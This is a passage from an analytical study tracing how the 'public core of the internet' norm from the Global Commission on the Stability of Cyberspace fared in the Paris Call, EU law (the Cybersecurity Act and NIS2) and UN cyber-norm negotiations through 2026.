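The United States was the most important late signatory. The Trump administration had declined to join, according to Axios' *U.S. joins global cybersecurity partnership ignored by Trump* (2021). Vice President Kamala Harris announced American support in Paris on 10 November 2021, and the EU itself joined the next day, in addition to its members.

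The State Department was careful to limit what its endorsement meant. In *The United States Supports the Paris Call for Trust and Security*, its spokesman, Price (2021), said the decision "does not mark a change in U.S. Government policy". He called the Call's language "broadly framed" and said the United States would interpret it in line with its existing commitments. He also said that developing norms of state behaviour was "uniquely the role and responsibility of states", an odd claim to make while endorsing a text that borrows from a private commission. He did not mention the public core.

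The US may have signed partly as a gesture to France. Nextgov's *US, EU Join French President's Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (2021) placed the signing in the context of a recent American submarine deal with Australia that had left France out.

China and Russia had still not signed at that point. Companies could join without their governments, and EU Reporter's *#Huawei joins #ParisCall for trust and security in #Cyberspace* recorded that Huawei did. Huawei's support mattered because its equipment carries much of the world's traffic, but the company could not commit the Chinese state to anything. China and Russia are critical states, in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, for a norm about attacks on the internet's infrastructure.

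### What signatories had to do

The Paris Call required very little of its supporters. The AICGS's *Paris Call FAQ* (2018) describes it as a "political declaration". The Call has no legal force, no secretariat of its own, no reporting duty and no procedure for complaints. The only follow-up in its text is an agreement to meet again in 2019, at the Paris Peace Forum (a yearly French conference first held the week of the launch) and at the next Internet Governance Forum in Berlin.

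Signatories did not have to agree with all of the Paris Call. Access Now signed on the first day, but its *Paris Call for Trust and Stability in Cyberspace* (2018) identified parts that the group did not support and wanted changed. The Internet Society, which had helped to fund the commission, also signed but called the declaration "only the start" and said that security would not come from a treaty or declaration.

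Supporters did organise some work afterwards, including workshops on elections. For the public core, the Paris Call website gives the example of Nameshield, a French company that sells protected domain name services, which make the DNS harder to attack. In practice, "prevent" can therefore mean that a company contributes to the second aim by selling security services, without any government having to change what its intelligence service does.

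The nearest thing to monitoring was a plan by The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), the think tank that had helped to run the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace. It proposed a working group on the public core that would refine the concept, try to agree on what counts as a violation, and "explore options for implementation and monitoring", which fell far short of checking anyone's conduct. When the commission presented its final report in Berlin in November 2019, audience members asked how implementation could work in a world of power and interests. Alexander Klimburg, the commission's director, answered a related question about the number of competing initiatives, saying that they should aim for coherence rather than merge. The commission's secretariat closed after December 2021, according to HCSS's *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC)*, which removed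 the body most likely to keep pressing the matter.

The German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* was more optimistic about the Call's prospects. It described the Call's strength as building the capacity to carry out norms from the bottom up. It also recommended a liaison hub, more contact with Africa and Asia, and concrete goals for each working group, which suggests that the groups lacked such goals.

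The Call still has some standing as a model. In July 2026 the Paris Peace Forum (2026) presented INTAiC, a platform where governments, companies and researchers pool evidence about AI-driven cyber threats, and described it as building on "the spirit of the Paris Call". The Paris Peace Forum's *Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* lists about 80 states, roughly the same number as in 2021.

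### Was the endorsement worth anything?

The obvious objection is that governments will sign almost anything that doesn't commit them to act. Britain, for example, signed at the launch as an EU member, endorsing a text that included the phrase "public core". In 2020 it told the OEWG that it fully supported protecting the internet's general availability but remained "concerned about the concept of internet having a public core". A government's signature is therefore weak evidence that it accepts the ideas in the text.

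The Call did give the phrase a standing that the commission could not. In 2017 it was the wording of 28 private individuals, but from November 2018 a diplomat could present it as language that 51 governments had already accepted, including the threshold. France also achieved this without Russia or China, which could have blocked the text in a UN expert group but could only decline to sign the Call.

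Some commissioners expected norms to work slowly. One told the session on launch day that nobody can force Japan, Iceland or Norway to stop whaling, but that other countries keep raising the subject, which makes the rest of those three countries' diplomacy a little harder. The commissioner hoped that the United States, Russia and China would one day hear similar complaints about the internet. Such complaints are easier to make when there is a widely endorsed text to point to.

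This defence is right about the signatures but overstates the Call's role in the wording, which the commission had already settled. When the Netherlands took the norm to the OEWG in 2020, it used the commission's wording, "neither conduct nor knowingly allow", rather than the Call's.

On the four grades of adoption, the 81 states that had signed the Call at the latest count have therefore endorsed the idea that the public core deserves protection. They have not endorsed the commission's norm by signing, because a government can sign the Call without pledging to leave the public core alone.

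## The European Union: from a norm of restraint to a task in law

Governments could sign the Paris Call without changing anything at home, but the European Union put the public core into legislation. Its *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) is a regulation, an EU law that applies directly in every member state. It sets up a system for certifying the security of digital products and gives the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a permanent mandate and more to do. The public core is included in ENISA's tasks.

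The GCSC treated the Act as a victory, but described it too generously, because the law doesn't require anyone to refrain from attacking the core. The GCSC's statement on the law quoted Marietje Schaake, who was a GCSC commissioner and a member of the European Parliament (MEP), on "the EU's adoption of the norm". Its briefing for ICANN described the norm as "codified".

### Two passages with two ancestors

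An EU law opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for it. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles that follow, but only the articles create obligations. Recital 23 of the Act describes the public core of the open internet as "its main protocols and infrastructure, which are a global public good". It adds that ENISA should support the core's security and stability.

The recital gives three protocols as examples: the DNS; the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce routes to one another; and IPv6, the newer version of the protocol that gives machines their addresses. It also mentions the running of top-level domains, such as .org, and of the root zone, the master list at the top of the DNS.

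The binding text is in Article 5, which lists ENISA's tasks in developing EU policy and law. The consolidated version of February 2025 still requires the agency to help member states and EU institutions develop and promote policies for "sustaining the general availability or integrity" of the public core.

The recital's description of the core comes almost word for word from the Dutch report of 2015, but the article's phrase "general availability or integrity" is the GCSC's, from 2017. The "or" shows where the phrase came from. It suits the GCSC's prohibition, because damage to either property should count as a breach. The article, however, speaks of "sustaining" these properties, where "and" would fit better, since an internet that stays up but sends people to forged websites is not much use. The EastWest Institute's *European Union Embeds Protection of the Public Core of the Internet* (2019)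 misquoted the article as "availability and integrity", which is probably what a drafter starting afresh would have written.

The lawmakers did not adopt the GCSC's May 2018 definition of the public core. The recital's list is open-ended, but it omits cables and certificates, two of the four elements in that definition. Article 2 defines more than twenty terms, but not the public core. The recital is therefore ENISA's only guide to what it is supposed to help protect.

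The word "open" is also new. It appears in neither the Dutch recommendation nor the GCSC's norm, and it probably reflects the EU's dislike of plans to close off national sections of the network.

### Marietje Schaake's part

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in September 2017, two months before the GCSC published its norm in New Delhi, so the proposal can't have contained the GCSC's words. They entered the text while the bill was before the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit.

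In May 2018, the GCSC (2018) announced that Schaake had proposed amendments on the public core to Parliament's industry committee, which led work on the bill. To support them, she called protecting the core an "emerging norm" that the GCSC backed. She also told her colleagues that the GCSC had received its mandate from the conclusions of the 2015 conference in The Hague. That claim made the GCSC sound more official than it was, since its founders had set its goals themselves. The announcement introduced Schaake only as an MEP, while the 2019 statement gave both of her titles.

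Schaake was also trying to amend a resolution on cyber defence in the foreign affairs committee. One amendment would have had Parliament endorse the GCSC's norm in full, including the words "should not conduct or knowingly allow". The resolution was the natural place for a rule about attacks, but such resolutions only express Parliament's opinion and do not bind governments.

Some evidence suggests that the final recital derives from her amendments. The day after the announcement, CircleID's *EU Integrating New Norms of Cyberwar Into Security Policies* (2018) relayed a report from The Register, a technology news site, that Parliament had been asked to adopt rules for online conflict that would put "DNS, border gateway protocol and IPv6" off limits. Recital 23 lists the same three protocols in the same order. The GCSC's norm names no protocols, so the reporter may well have found them in Schaake's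 amendments.

This doesn't show that Schaake wrote the text that became law. Parltrack, a website that follows bills through the European Parliament, lists 1,053 amendments to this one. It names the German MEP Angelika Niebler as rapporteur, the member who steers a bill through Parliament, and six "shadow" rapporteurs from other political groups. Schaake was not among them, so others had to take up her proposal when Parliament negotiated with the Council.

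It is also unclear when the language was accepted. The European Parliament's *EU Cybersecurity Agency (ENISA) and information and communication technology cybersecurity certification* (2018) summarizes the main changes in the industry committee's report and does not mention the public core. The Council had settled its position on 8 June, a month before the committee adopted its report, according to a note attached to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018). By March 2019, the European Parliament was listing policies on the public core among ENISA's tasks. Either the committee's report already had the language, as a detail too small for the summary, or the negotiators added it in the autumn, around the time the EU's governments were signing the Paris Call.

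Schaake brought the norm to the people writing the law and probably supplied the recital's list, but someone else may have written the wording of Article 5. Parliament passed the Act on 12 March 2019 by 586 votes to 44, with 36 abstentions. The Council approved it on 9 April, and it entered into force on 27 June. The large majority is weak evidence of support for the public core norm, which was a small part of a long bill about an agency and product certificates.

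### From abstaining to protecting

The GCSC had told everyone capable of damaging the core not to do so. Article 5 gives ENISA the task of helping others write policies, and places no obligation on any government.

Suppose the military intelligence service of an EU country corrupts the internet's routing system to cut off an enemy, and the false routes spread until half a continent loses its connection. If the service meant to do such damage, it has broken the GCSC's norm but not the Cybersecurity Act. The only duty in Article 5 is ENISA's duty to assist, and under Article 1 the Act does not affect the member states' powers over defence and national security. The government could still ask ENISA for advice on protecting its own networks from the same technique.

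ENISA's duty is also light. The agency must avoid duplicating member states' work. Article 5 also requires it to prepare an annual report on security incidents notified by governments, telecoms companies and providers of electronic trust services, but nothing in that list concerns the public core. If ENISA did very little about the core, it would be hard to show that it had broken the law.

The EU dropped the words "intentionally and substantially" along with the prohibition. A protective task needs no such threshold, since no one objects if an agency also deals with small faults. ENISA can therefore work on mistyped routing instructions and ordinary crime, which the norm mostly does not cover. Because routing mistakes are common, this work may help the average user more than a rule about deliberate attacks.

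The EU's lawmakers could not have kept the norm's prohibition for governments. The Act rests on Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which allows laws for the proper functioning of the internal market, and the treaties leave national security to each member state. A law about the internal market could hardly restrict which targets the French or German armed forces attack. For private attackers, a 2013 directive already required member states to make disrupting computer systems a crime. The half of the norm that addresses non-state actors was therefore more or less law in Europe before the GCSC existed, but there was no such rule for governments.

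Another provision, on software flaws, was weakened somewhat between the committee and the final Act. In July 2018 the industry committee wanted ENISA to help member states and EU institutions set up "government vulnerability disclosure review processes", with independent oversight. These reviews decide whether an official body should reveal a flaw it knows of, and the GCSC published its norm in favour of them four months later. Under Article 6 of the final Act, ENISA helps with policies for disclosing flaws "on a voluntary basis", but the Act omits the reviews and the oversight. This change is what one would expect if governments accept tasks for an agency more easily than checks on their own intelligence services, though it is a single example and the reasons for it may have been technical.

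### The duty on member states

A second law, the NIS2 Directive (European Union (2022)), addressed governments directly. It deals with the security of essential services such as energy, transport and telecommunications. As a directive, it set requirements that each EU country had to write into its own law by October 2024.

Article 7 of NIS2 requires every member state to have a national cybersecurity strategy and lists policies that the strategy must include. One concerns the public core of the open internet, including, where relevant, the security of undersea communications cables. The GCSC's definition had included the cables from the start, but the 2019 recital did not mention them.

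The clause in NIS2 covers availability and integrity, and restores confidentiality, which the GCSC had left out. Because the clause is part of a list of protective policies, it only requires governments to stop others from tapping their cables, whereas a norm of restraint would have barred them from tapping cables themselves. A government can encrypt the traffic on its own cables, tap someone else's, and still comply fully with the directive. Like the Cybersecurity Act, NIS2 leaves national security to the member states.

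Still, NIS2 is the first text in this history to give states a legal duty that mentions the public core. States must have a policy, but the directive does not specify how good it must be, so a government could probably satisfy this clause with a few paragraphs in its strategy.

Outsiders also can't easily compare what governments do about such norms. *A UN Effect?* (Pawlak 2026), a study for the think tank Interface, found that no EU member state had published a full account of how it carries out the UN's 11 norms. Czechia came closest, as the only UN member to have published its answers to the UN disarmament research institute's questionnaire on them.

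The negotiations over NIS2 also exposed a problem with protecting infrastructure by regulating it. The European Commission's draft covered root name servers, the machines that answer queries about the root zone. In its draft report on the bill, the industry committee of the European Parliament (2021) wanted them out of scope, arguing that regulating them contradicted the EU's own vision of an open and unfragmented network and could encourage governments that want to run the internet from the top down. The final directive exempts them.

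This applied the Dutch argument of 2015, that governments should not interfere with the core, to a new setting. A government that regulates the people who run the core is intervening in it, even if the aim is to protect it, and other governments may copy the method for worse reasons. A norm of restraint avoids this problem because a state can comply by doing nothing.

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC) seems to have had a similar worry. In September 2021 it welcomed the way the Cybersecurity Act had "fully integrated" the concept of the public core. It then issued a clarification, prompted by "more recent references to the norm", stressing its support for the existing multistakeholder management of the internet and calling the norm one of "non-interference". The announcement did not identify the references, which may have been in that year's UN reports or in the NIS2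 bill, then before Parliament.

| Text | Who has to act | What they should do | Would a state break it by attacking the core? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCSC norm, 2017 | State and non-state actors | Not damage the core, and not knowingly allow others to | Yes, if the damage is intentional, substantial and general |
| Paris Call, 2018 | Signatories, together | Prevent such damage | Not clearly |
| Cybersecurity Act, Article 5, 2019 | ENISA | Help governments and EU institutions with protective policies | No |
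| NIS2, Article 7, 2022 | Member states | Include the core in their national strategies | No |

### What the EU told the United Nations

Even if EU law could not include the prohibition, the EU could still argue for it in diplomacy. In 2020 governments were commenting on early drafts of the OEWG's report. According to *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core*, the EU, Brazil, Switzerland, Germany and the Netherlands were among those in favour of including the public core.

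The EU also wrote that critical infrastructure was "increasingly becoming transnational and interdependent". This was close to the Dutch argument that the public core should be treated as critical infrastructure that belongs to no single country, and so should come under existing UN norms. The Netherlands and Germany wanted to attach the GCSC's text to two of these norms, 13(f) and 13(g). Under 13(g), states should protect their own critical infrastructure.

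Not all EU members agreed on the details. Estonia, whose former foreign minister had chaired the GCSC, complained that the idea of transnational infrastructure was unclear and pointed out that most such infrastructure lies within some country's jurisdiction.

The EU's cybersecurity strategy of December 2020 focused again on protection. It announced plans to create a European DNS service, which would look up addresses for users who now depend on a few large foreign companies, and to draw up a contingency plan in case the global root system failed. Both are sensible precautions against attack, but neither limits what a European government may do to others.

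By 2026 the EU was presenting its own laws as evidence that the UN norms work. In July it prepared a contribution with examples of EU policy for each of the 11 norms, for the first plenary session of the Global Mechanism, the UN's new permanent body. The public core is not one of the 11, so any EU work on it has to go under another heading, most naturally critical infrastructure. In the UN talks, Russia, Iran and Cuba say that the discussion has overemphasised existing norms and want new, binding rules. Pawlak explains that European governments can use a catalogue like the EU's to answer them by showing that the existing norms already have effects.

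### The strongest adoption, or a different norm?

The norm arguably did best in the EU. Two binding EU laws name the public core, which the UN reports do not. The first assigned a task to a permanent agency, and the second placed a duty on 27 governments. Unlike support for a declaration, these laws do not depend on the goodwill of whoever is foreign minister.

The case against counting the Cybersecurity Act and NIS2 as adoption of the GCSC's 2017 norm is that they require protection, whereas the norm calls for restraint. The UN's list puts restraint in norm 13(f) and protection in norm 13(g), and a state could follow either one while ignoring the other. The EU could therefore pass any number of protective laws without promising not to attack.

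The case that the EU has not adopted the norm is stronger. Schaake was right that the EU had committed itself to protecting the technical foundation of the internet, but this was not "adoption of the norm", because neither law contains the prohibition that made the GCSC's sentence a norm of restraint. On the four grades, the EU has enacted the protection of the public core but has only endorsed the prohibition, through its members' signatures and its comments at the UN.

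The same thing seems to have happened to other cyber norms in Europe. Pawlak identified 55 EU measures that help carry out the UN's 11 norms and concluded that the EU had put positive commitments into practice more readily than prohibitive ones. Some of this difference comes from his method. He left out national activities, and the EU itself has no army or intelligence service whose restraint he could have observed. He also notes that restraint is harder to detect than a new law or agency. But these limits apply to any attempt to write a norm of restraint into EU law, so the finding is a fair guide to what advocates can expect from the EU.

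If European networks check routing announcements and DNS entries more carefully, the internet's core becomes harder for anyone to attack, including attackers who have never heard of the norm. Someone who cares mainly about keeping the internet running might reasonably prefer this protection to a promise that nobody can verify. But it mostly helps those who have it, and the GCSC's norm was supposed to cover everyone who uses the internet, including people in countries that can't afford much security.

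The phrase may not stay in the Cybersecurity Act either. *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), which the European Commission proposed in January 2026, would repeal the Act and replace it with a new regulation if Parliament and the Council approve. The repeal would end ENISA's task under Article 5 unless the new regulation includes the same task. The clause in NIS2 is separate. Lawmakers could drop the task without any government having to explain a change of position on attacking the core, because no government promised in the Act not to attack it.

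## The United Nations: the substance accepted without the name

Only governments can commit themselves to leaving the internet's core alone, and at the UN the governments most able to attack it negotiate with all the others. The OEWG of 2019–2021 worked by consensus, so China and Russia, which had not signed the Paris Call, could have blocked any sentence they disliked. In March 2021 all the members accepted a report in which they expressed concern about attacks that affect "the general availability or integrity of the Internet". This is the GCSC's phrase without the words "the public core of" before "the Internet".

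The OEWG published governments' written comments, so outsiders can follow the phrase from draft to draft. The fullest account is Broeders's *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core*. He is hardly neutral, since he led the team that proposed protecting the public core in 2015 and the Dutch foreign ministry funded the article, but he mostly quotes documents that others can check. He also warns that the documents are incomplete, because well-staffed foreign ministries write more comments than small ones and some governments write nothing so as to avoid committing themselves.

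### Guidance for an old norm

In 2020 the Netherlands submitted the GCSC's sentence, unchanged, to both UN groups and asked states to read it as guidance for implementing norm 13(f), against damaging critical infrastructure. That would also bring the public core under norm 13(g), on protecting such infrastructure. The Dutch wanted states to interpret the existing norms as covering infrastructure shared between countries, rather than add a twelfth norm.

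This made the proposal much easier to support. In its comments on the first draft, Germany (2020) saw "primarily room for upgrading and enhancing existing norms and not for introducing new norms". It listed the Dutch text among the proposals it found particularly useful, which it could hardly have done if the Dutch had presented the same text as a new norm. Estonia (2021) likewise called putting the existing norms into operation "paramount".

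Western governments probably also had a tactical reason for leaving the list of 11 alone. If they had asked for a new norm on the public core, they would have found it awkward to refuse new norms from other governments. Hellerstein (2020), in *UN OEWG developments*, passed on an ICANN staff summary of comments related to ICANN's work. In one, China said that it and others had made "dozens of constructive proposals", on subjects such as cyber sovereignty and unilateral sanctions, and hoped to see them in the report. The Russian-sponsored resolution that created the OEWG also had its own set of 13 rules.

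Guidance carried less risk. Canada had already offered guidance on the 2015 norms, using text from the failed talks of 2016–17. Germany said this text was widely seen as useful and uncontroversial.

The Dutch were grafting, in Finnemore and Hollis's sense, and this limited their proposal, because guidance can't go further than the norm it explains. The proposal took on 13(f)'s condition about international law, which the GCSC had left out. Norm 13(f) also addresses only states, whereas the GCSC had private attackers in mind as well. Under 13(f), a state should not "knowingly support" damage to critical infrastructure, which is much weaker than the GCSC's "knowingly allow", since a government can allow damage by doing nothing.

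### What governments made of it

The OEWG's chair, the Swiss diplomat Jürg Lauber, published a "pre-draft" of the report on 11 March 2020. He listed protection for "the general availability or integrity of the public core of the Internet" among the ideas that states had put forward. His version kept the name "public core" but no longer said who should refrain from what. The pandemic prevented delegates from discussing the draft in person at the end of March as planned, so Lauber asked for written comments, which is why so many governments' reasons are on record.

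The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace later counted 49 comments from states, 18 of which referred to the public core "directly or indirectly", and took this as evidence of a common concern. The count shows attention to the idea but not necessarily support for it, since governments that objected to the term also had to refer to it. The 18 presumably include China and Britain, which both objected.

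The supporters (Brazil, Germany, Switzerland, the EU and the Netherlands) wanted the public core included under both threats and norms. Switzerland argued, much as Germany did, that the proposal could give "valuable guidance to existing norms". Brazil argued that election systems deserved "the same protection accorded to the public core of the Internet", although no UN text yet protected the core.

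China wanted to leave the public core out of the report, writing that time was short and that the report should avoid "concepts that have not gained global consensus yet". That is a fair point about a consensus document, but China did not apply it to its own proposals on cyber sovereignty, which also lacked global consensus. China may also have disliked the concept. Broeders notes that some states reject the idea that the core is a global public good. They insist that the internet is ultimately physical, so each part of it falls under the sovereignty of the state where it is located.

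Britain supported the aim but disliked the term "public core", probably because it sounds like something a public authority should run. Britain wanted companies and engineers to keep running the internet.

Lauber's draft also mentioned "supranational critical information infrastructure" as a possible special category that all states would share responsibility for protecting. The United States, Japan and Estonia had concerns about this idea. Some delegates spoke of "transnational" or "trans-border" infrastructure, and the Americans were unsure whether these terms meant the same thing, or what a "special category" or a "shared responsibility" would involve. Japan feared that such unclear concepts would lead governments to undervalue national infrastructure.

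The best explanation for the unease is Estonia's objection that most of this infrastructure lies within some country's jurisdiction. If protecting a data centre in Tallinn is everyone's responsibility, other governments may expect a say in how Estonia protects it.

The Americans had another objection, which applied more directly to the public core. Singling out particular kinds of critical infrastructure, they wrote, "carries some risk of giving precedence to certain issues over others". Norm 13(f) covers all critical infrastructure, and if a text gives examples, readers may conclude that whatever it leaves out matters less. An engineer Woodcock consulted in 2017 had made much the same point about the GCSC's survey.

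Egypt and Pakistan wanted states first to agree on a definition of critical infrastructure and then to prohibit damage to it. Their proposal would have gone further than 13(f), because it did not exempt acts that international law allows. It would probably also have taken years, because other governments firmly held that each state should decide for itself what is critical.

Twelve civil society groups, including Access Now, also backed the Dutch approach and described the public core as a further specification of norms that states had already agreed. Microsoft, which had helped to fund the GCSC, quoted the GCSC's sentence in full but asked states for "a new norm", which the Dutch had been careful not to request. None of these organisations had a say in the consensus, and governments had kept those without UN accreditation out of the formal sessions, so the proposal depended on the states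 that sponsored it.

### How the name came out

Lauber's revised pre-draft still used the name, but he dropped it from the next version, the UN OEWG's *Draft substantive report (zero draft)* (2021), published on 19 January. He now wrote that states had drawn attention to "the importance of ensuring the general availability and integrity of the Internet". He put this in a discussion section, where he recorded views that not everyone shared, and did not mention the internet's availability in the section on threats. He also replaced "supranational" infrastructure with infrastructure that "crosses borders or jurisdictions", a description that did not suggest a new legal category.

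In February the Netherlands itself dropped the name. It told the group that it had contacted the countries with concerns and had arrived at a new wording, "the technical infrastructure essential to the general availability or integrity of the internet". It asked for this wording under both threats and norms, and said that the idea had "earned its place as one of the recommendations". The Netherlands' *Written proposals to OEWG zero draft* (2021) repeated the request and referred to "convergence on the exact wording".

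The new wording was a good compromise. A government can agree that some equipment is essential to keeping the internet running without believing in a public core. The wording identifies the infrastructure by what it does, so states don't have to agree on a list. Most of it was the GCSC's own. The second half came from the public core norm, and the first half matches the GCSC's norm on elections, which protects "the technical infrastructure essential to elections".

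What happened to the idea then depended on its place in the document. Lauber was building consensus by steadily setting aside disputed text. In the next draft, which the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will lists under 1 March, he gathered the discussion sections into a separate part at the back. But he moved a version of the words about the internet into the part he expected everyone to accept.

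At the final session a week later, governments disagreed about whether the part at the back should stay in the report. The Netherlands, the EU, South Africa and others wanted to keep it there, while Russia wanted a separate document, according to Digital Watch's *5th Meeting of the third substantive session of the Open-Ended Working Group*. As Russia wanted, the text became a separate document, the UN OEWG's *Chair's Summary* (2021), which Lauber issued on his own responsibility and which does not represent a consensus. The summary includes the January wording about the internet. If Lauber had not also moved the idea into the main text of the report, it would have appeared only in the summary.

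In its comments on the first draft, APC, the civil society network behind the Internet Rights Charter of 2006, still asked for a reference to "not interfering with the public core", but the Dutch had already traded away the term "public core".

### What states agreed to in 2021

The OEWG adopted its report on 12 March 2021. The report mentions the internet's availability twice, first in its discussion of threats. States agreed that attacks on critical infrastructure that "impact the general availability or integrity of the Internet" are "a real and growing concern". In the January draft, that sentence referred to the financial system instead.

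The other mention, under norms, is in a sentence about hospitals. States concluded that the pandemic had shown the importance of protecting healthcare, while agreeing to protect all critical infrastructure, "along with endeavouring to ensure the general availability and integrity of the Internet". The internet clause is at most a commitment to try. Like the Paris Call's "prevent", it is about protection, so a state could try to keep the internet running at home while preparing to cut off a neighbour.

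The Dutch did not get their recommendation. The recommendations in the OEWG report restate norm 13(f) and don't mention the internet.

The GCSC described this result too generously, as it had the EU's law. It wrote that both UN reports of 2021 had "echoed the GCSC in calling on states to abstain" from interfering with the internet's availability and integrity. In the OEWG's report, the call to abstain and the words about the internet are in different paragraphs. A sympathetic reader can connect them by reasoning that an attack on the internet's availability is an attack on critical infrastructure, which states should not damage. But a government can reject this reasoning, because under the same report each state decides which infrastructure is critical.

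Even supporters read the text differently. IGF's *Norm on the Internet's General Availability and Integrity* (2021), a workshop announcement for that year's Internet Governance Forum, treats the clause from the hospital sentence as a norm in its own right. IGF's *Protecting the Public Core* (2021), for another session at the forum, calls the UN's wording an "enhanced interpretation" of the existing norm on critical infrastructure, which is a weaker claim and closer to the text.

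"Enhanced interpretation" describes the GGE's report even better. The GGE's experts, who included Chinese, Russian, American and British officials, finished their work in May 2021. They added what Kastelic calls an "additional layer of understanding" to the 11 norms, so they had room for more detail than the OEWG. In their guidance on 13(f), they wrote that critical infrastructure may also include infrastructure that serves several states, such as "the technical infrastructure essential to the general availability or integrity of the Internet".

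That is the Dutch wording from February, and it appears under the norm where the Dutch had wanted it from the start. Broeders had expected something like this. After the OEWG had finished but before the GGE had, he argued that no government in the GGE could now deny that the subject mattered, and that people would expect the GGE, as the smaller group, to be more precise.

Norm 13(f) is a norm of restraint, so the GGE's example restores the restraint that France and the EU had left out. An intelligence service that corrupts the routing system and cuts off half a continent does not break the EU's Cybersecurity Act, but on the GGE's reading it may well break 13(f). Its government could still argue that the operation was lawful and so fell outside 13(f), or that it had never accepted this equipment as critical, since the experts wrote only that critical infrastructure "may" include it. But it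 would have to reconcile either argument with a text that its own diplomats accepted when the General Assembly later welcomed the GGE's report.

| Text | Wording | Position in the document |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch proposal, 2020 | The GCSC's full sentence | Proposed as guidance for norm 13(f) |
| Pre-draft, March 2020 | "the general availability or integrity of the public core of the Internet" | List of states' proposals |
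| Zero draft, January 2021 | "the general availability and integrity of the Internet" | Discussion section, without full agreement |
| Dutch compromise, February 2021 | "the technical infrastructure essential to the general availability or integrity of the internet" | Proposed for threats, norms and recommendations |
| OEWG report, March 2021 | "the general availability or integrity of the Internet" (with "and" under norms) | Threats, and a clause under norms |
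| GGE report, May 2021 | The Dutch compromise | Guidance on norm 13(f) |

### Russia takes up the name

Six months after the OEWG's report, Russia began to campaign with "public core", the term that the Dutch had dropped. It did so at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency where governments make the decisions. In its *Risk Analysis of the Existing Internet Governance and Operational Model* (2021), submitted to an ITU working group on 9 September, Russia complained that no international legal act guaranteed the "integrity and security of the Internet's public core". It argued that the organisations running the core had no international status and that neither the big technology companies nor whole sectors of the industry could cope with the dangers, so "it is the states that must act as guarantors" of the core. Russia attached the GCSC's 2018 definition, with the norm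 printed at the top.

A companion paper, the Russian Federation's *Proposals on the Topic for Next Open Consultations* (2021), used the GCSC's definition as an agenda for treaty talks, though Woodcock had imagined an officer using the list to cross out targets. The paper proposed a public consultation on whether to draft one legal instrument for the whole public core or several. It listed the definition's four elements as possible subjects and asked which should come first.

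Some of Russia's complaints had substance. ICANN and several other organisations that run parts of the core are legally based in the United States and must obey American sanctions, so a decision in Washington could in principle deprive people in another country of addresses, domain names or certificates. Someone who sees the core as a global public good might well ask why one government should have that power. Domain Incite, a domain name industry news site, reported that ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, thought some of the positions he saw at the ITU were "more mainstream" than five years earlier. Tatiana Tropina, a cybersecurity policy expert, found Russia's points "scary because they can speak to many governments".

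Other items on Russia's list of risks had little to do with keeping the internet running. One was the encryption of DNS queries, which makes it harder for governments to block websites and intercept traffic. The Dutch report of 2015 had treated government tampering with the DNS to block websites as damage to the core, whereas Russia's paper listed a technology that hinders such blocking as a risk.

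The GCSC's clarification of 22 September, the day before the working group met, replied to Russia, whose paper it cites in a footnote. The GCSC distinguished governance "on" the internet from governance "of" the internet. It said the norm concerns how states and others behave on the network, not who should run it. ICANN, the regional registries that hand out addresses, and other nongovernmental bodies already looked after most of the core, and the norm did not imply that they did it badly.

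The GCSC also pointed out that its definition expressly protects the processes through which engineers write and maintain technical standards, most of which are not led by states. A government that took over those processes could therefore be interfering with the core. It also noted that Russia had written of the core's "stability", "security" and "resilience", whereas the norm protects its availability and integrity. Russia's terms are looser, and a government could use them to justify a great deal of regulation.

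The GCSC was right about its own text, because a rule against damaging something does not give anyone authority over it. The ban on shelling hospitals, for example, does not entitle armies to run them.

But the GCSC had made the misreading easier than necessary. Under its norm, states should not "knowingly allow" others to do damage, and a government can claim that it needs power over network operators to comply. The definition is a long list of things to look after, which raises the question of who is looking after them. The name adds to the problem, since "public" can mean "belonging to the state" as well as "shared by everybody". The UN's 2021 wording gives a government in Russia's position less basis for this reading, because it has no special term to define and, in the GGE's report, is part of a norm against doing damage. Britain's unease about the term seems better founded after this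 episode than it did in 2020.

Russia continued to press the issue but, by its own account, achieved little. Its *Proposals to Discuss the Challenges and Lack of Operational Activity*, written for the group's next meeting in early 2022, still referred to the "Internet public core". Its *Proposal to Improve Work of Council Working Group* (2025) raised problems with the "reliability and stability of the global Internet". In 2026 Russia expressed "deep disappointment" with the working group and asked for a plan so that it "finally begins to produce practical results".

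### From the second OEWG to the Global Mechanism

The second OEWG, which finished in July 2025, still used the UN's wording, but mainly to describe a threat. Its final report, UN OEWG (2025), repeats almost word for word the 2021 sentence about attacks that affect the internet's general availability or integrity. In the next paragraph, on undersea cables and satellite networks, states warned that damage to these could affect "the technical infrastructure essential to the availability and integrity of the internet" over large areas. The report includes most of the Dutch compromise, which the first OEWG had not used.

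The section on norms is less encouraging for the idea's supporters. States discussed the norms on critical infrastructure, 13(f), 13(g) and 13(h), without mentioning the internet's availability, and again insisted that each state decides which infrastructure is critical. They reaffirmed both 2021 reports, so the GGE's guidance still stands. But although the latest report includes the warning about threats, a diplomat who wants to cite the restraint has to go back to a 2021 report.

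The second OEWG spent much of its time debating whether to have new norms. Kastelic describes a lasting division between the majority, which wanted to carry out the existing norms, and a smaller group that wanted new norms or binding rules. In 2024 the chair invited proposals for new voluntary norms and received some that dealt with artificial intelligence. States did not adopt any, but noted in the final report that they were still discussing such proposals. If the Dutch had presented the public core as a twelfth norm in 2020, it would probably still be under discussion too.

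The Global Mechanism inherited this dispute in 2026. States there also still have to complete a voluntary checklist of practical steps for carrying out each norm. The checklist is a good place to start for anyone who wants the UN to say more about the internet's infrastructure because, like the Dutch proposal, it adds detail to the existing norms without creating new ones.

The name seems to have few supporters left at the UN. The Netherlands gave it up to get agreement, and the GCSC, its main full-time advocate, closed its secretariat after 2021. Russia's use of the name also gave other governments a reason to be wary of it. The name is more likely to survive in EU law and the Paris Call, where nobody has to renegotiate the wording with Russia and China every few years.

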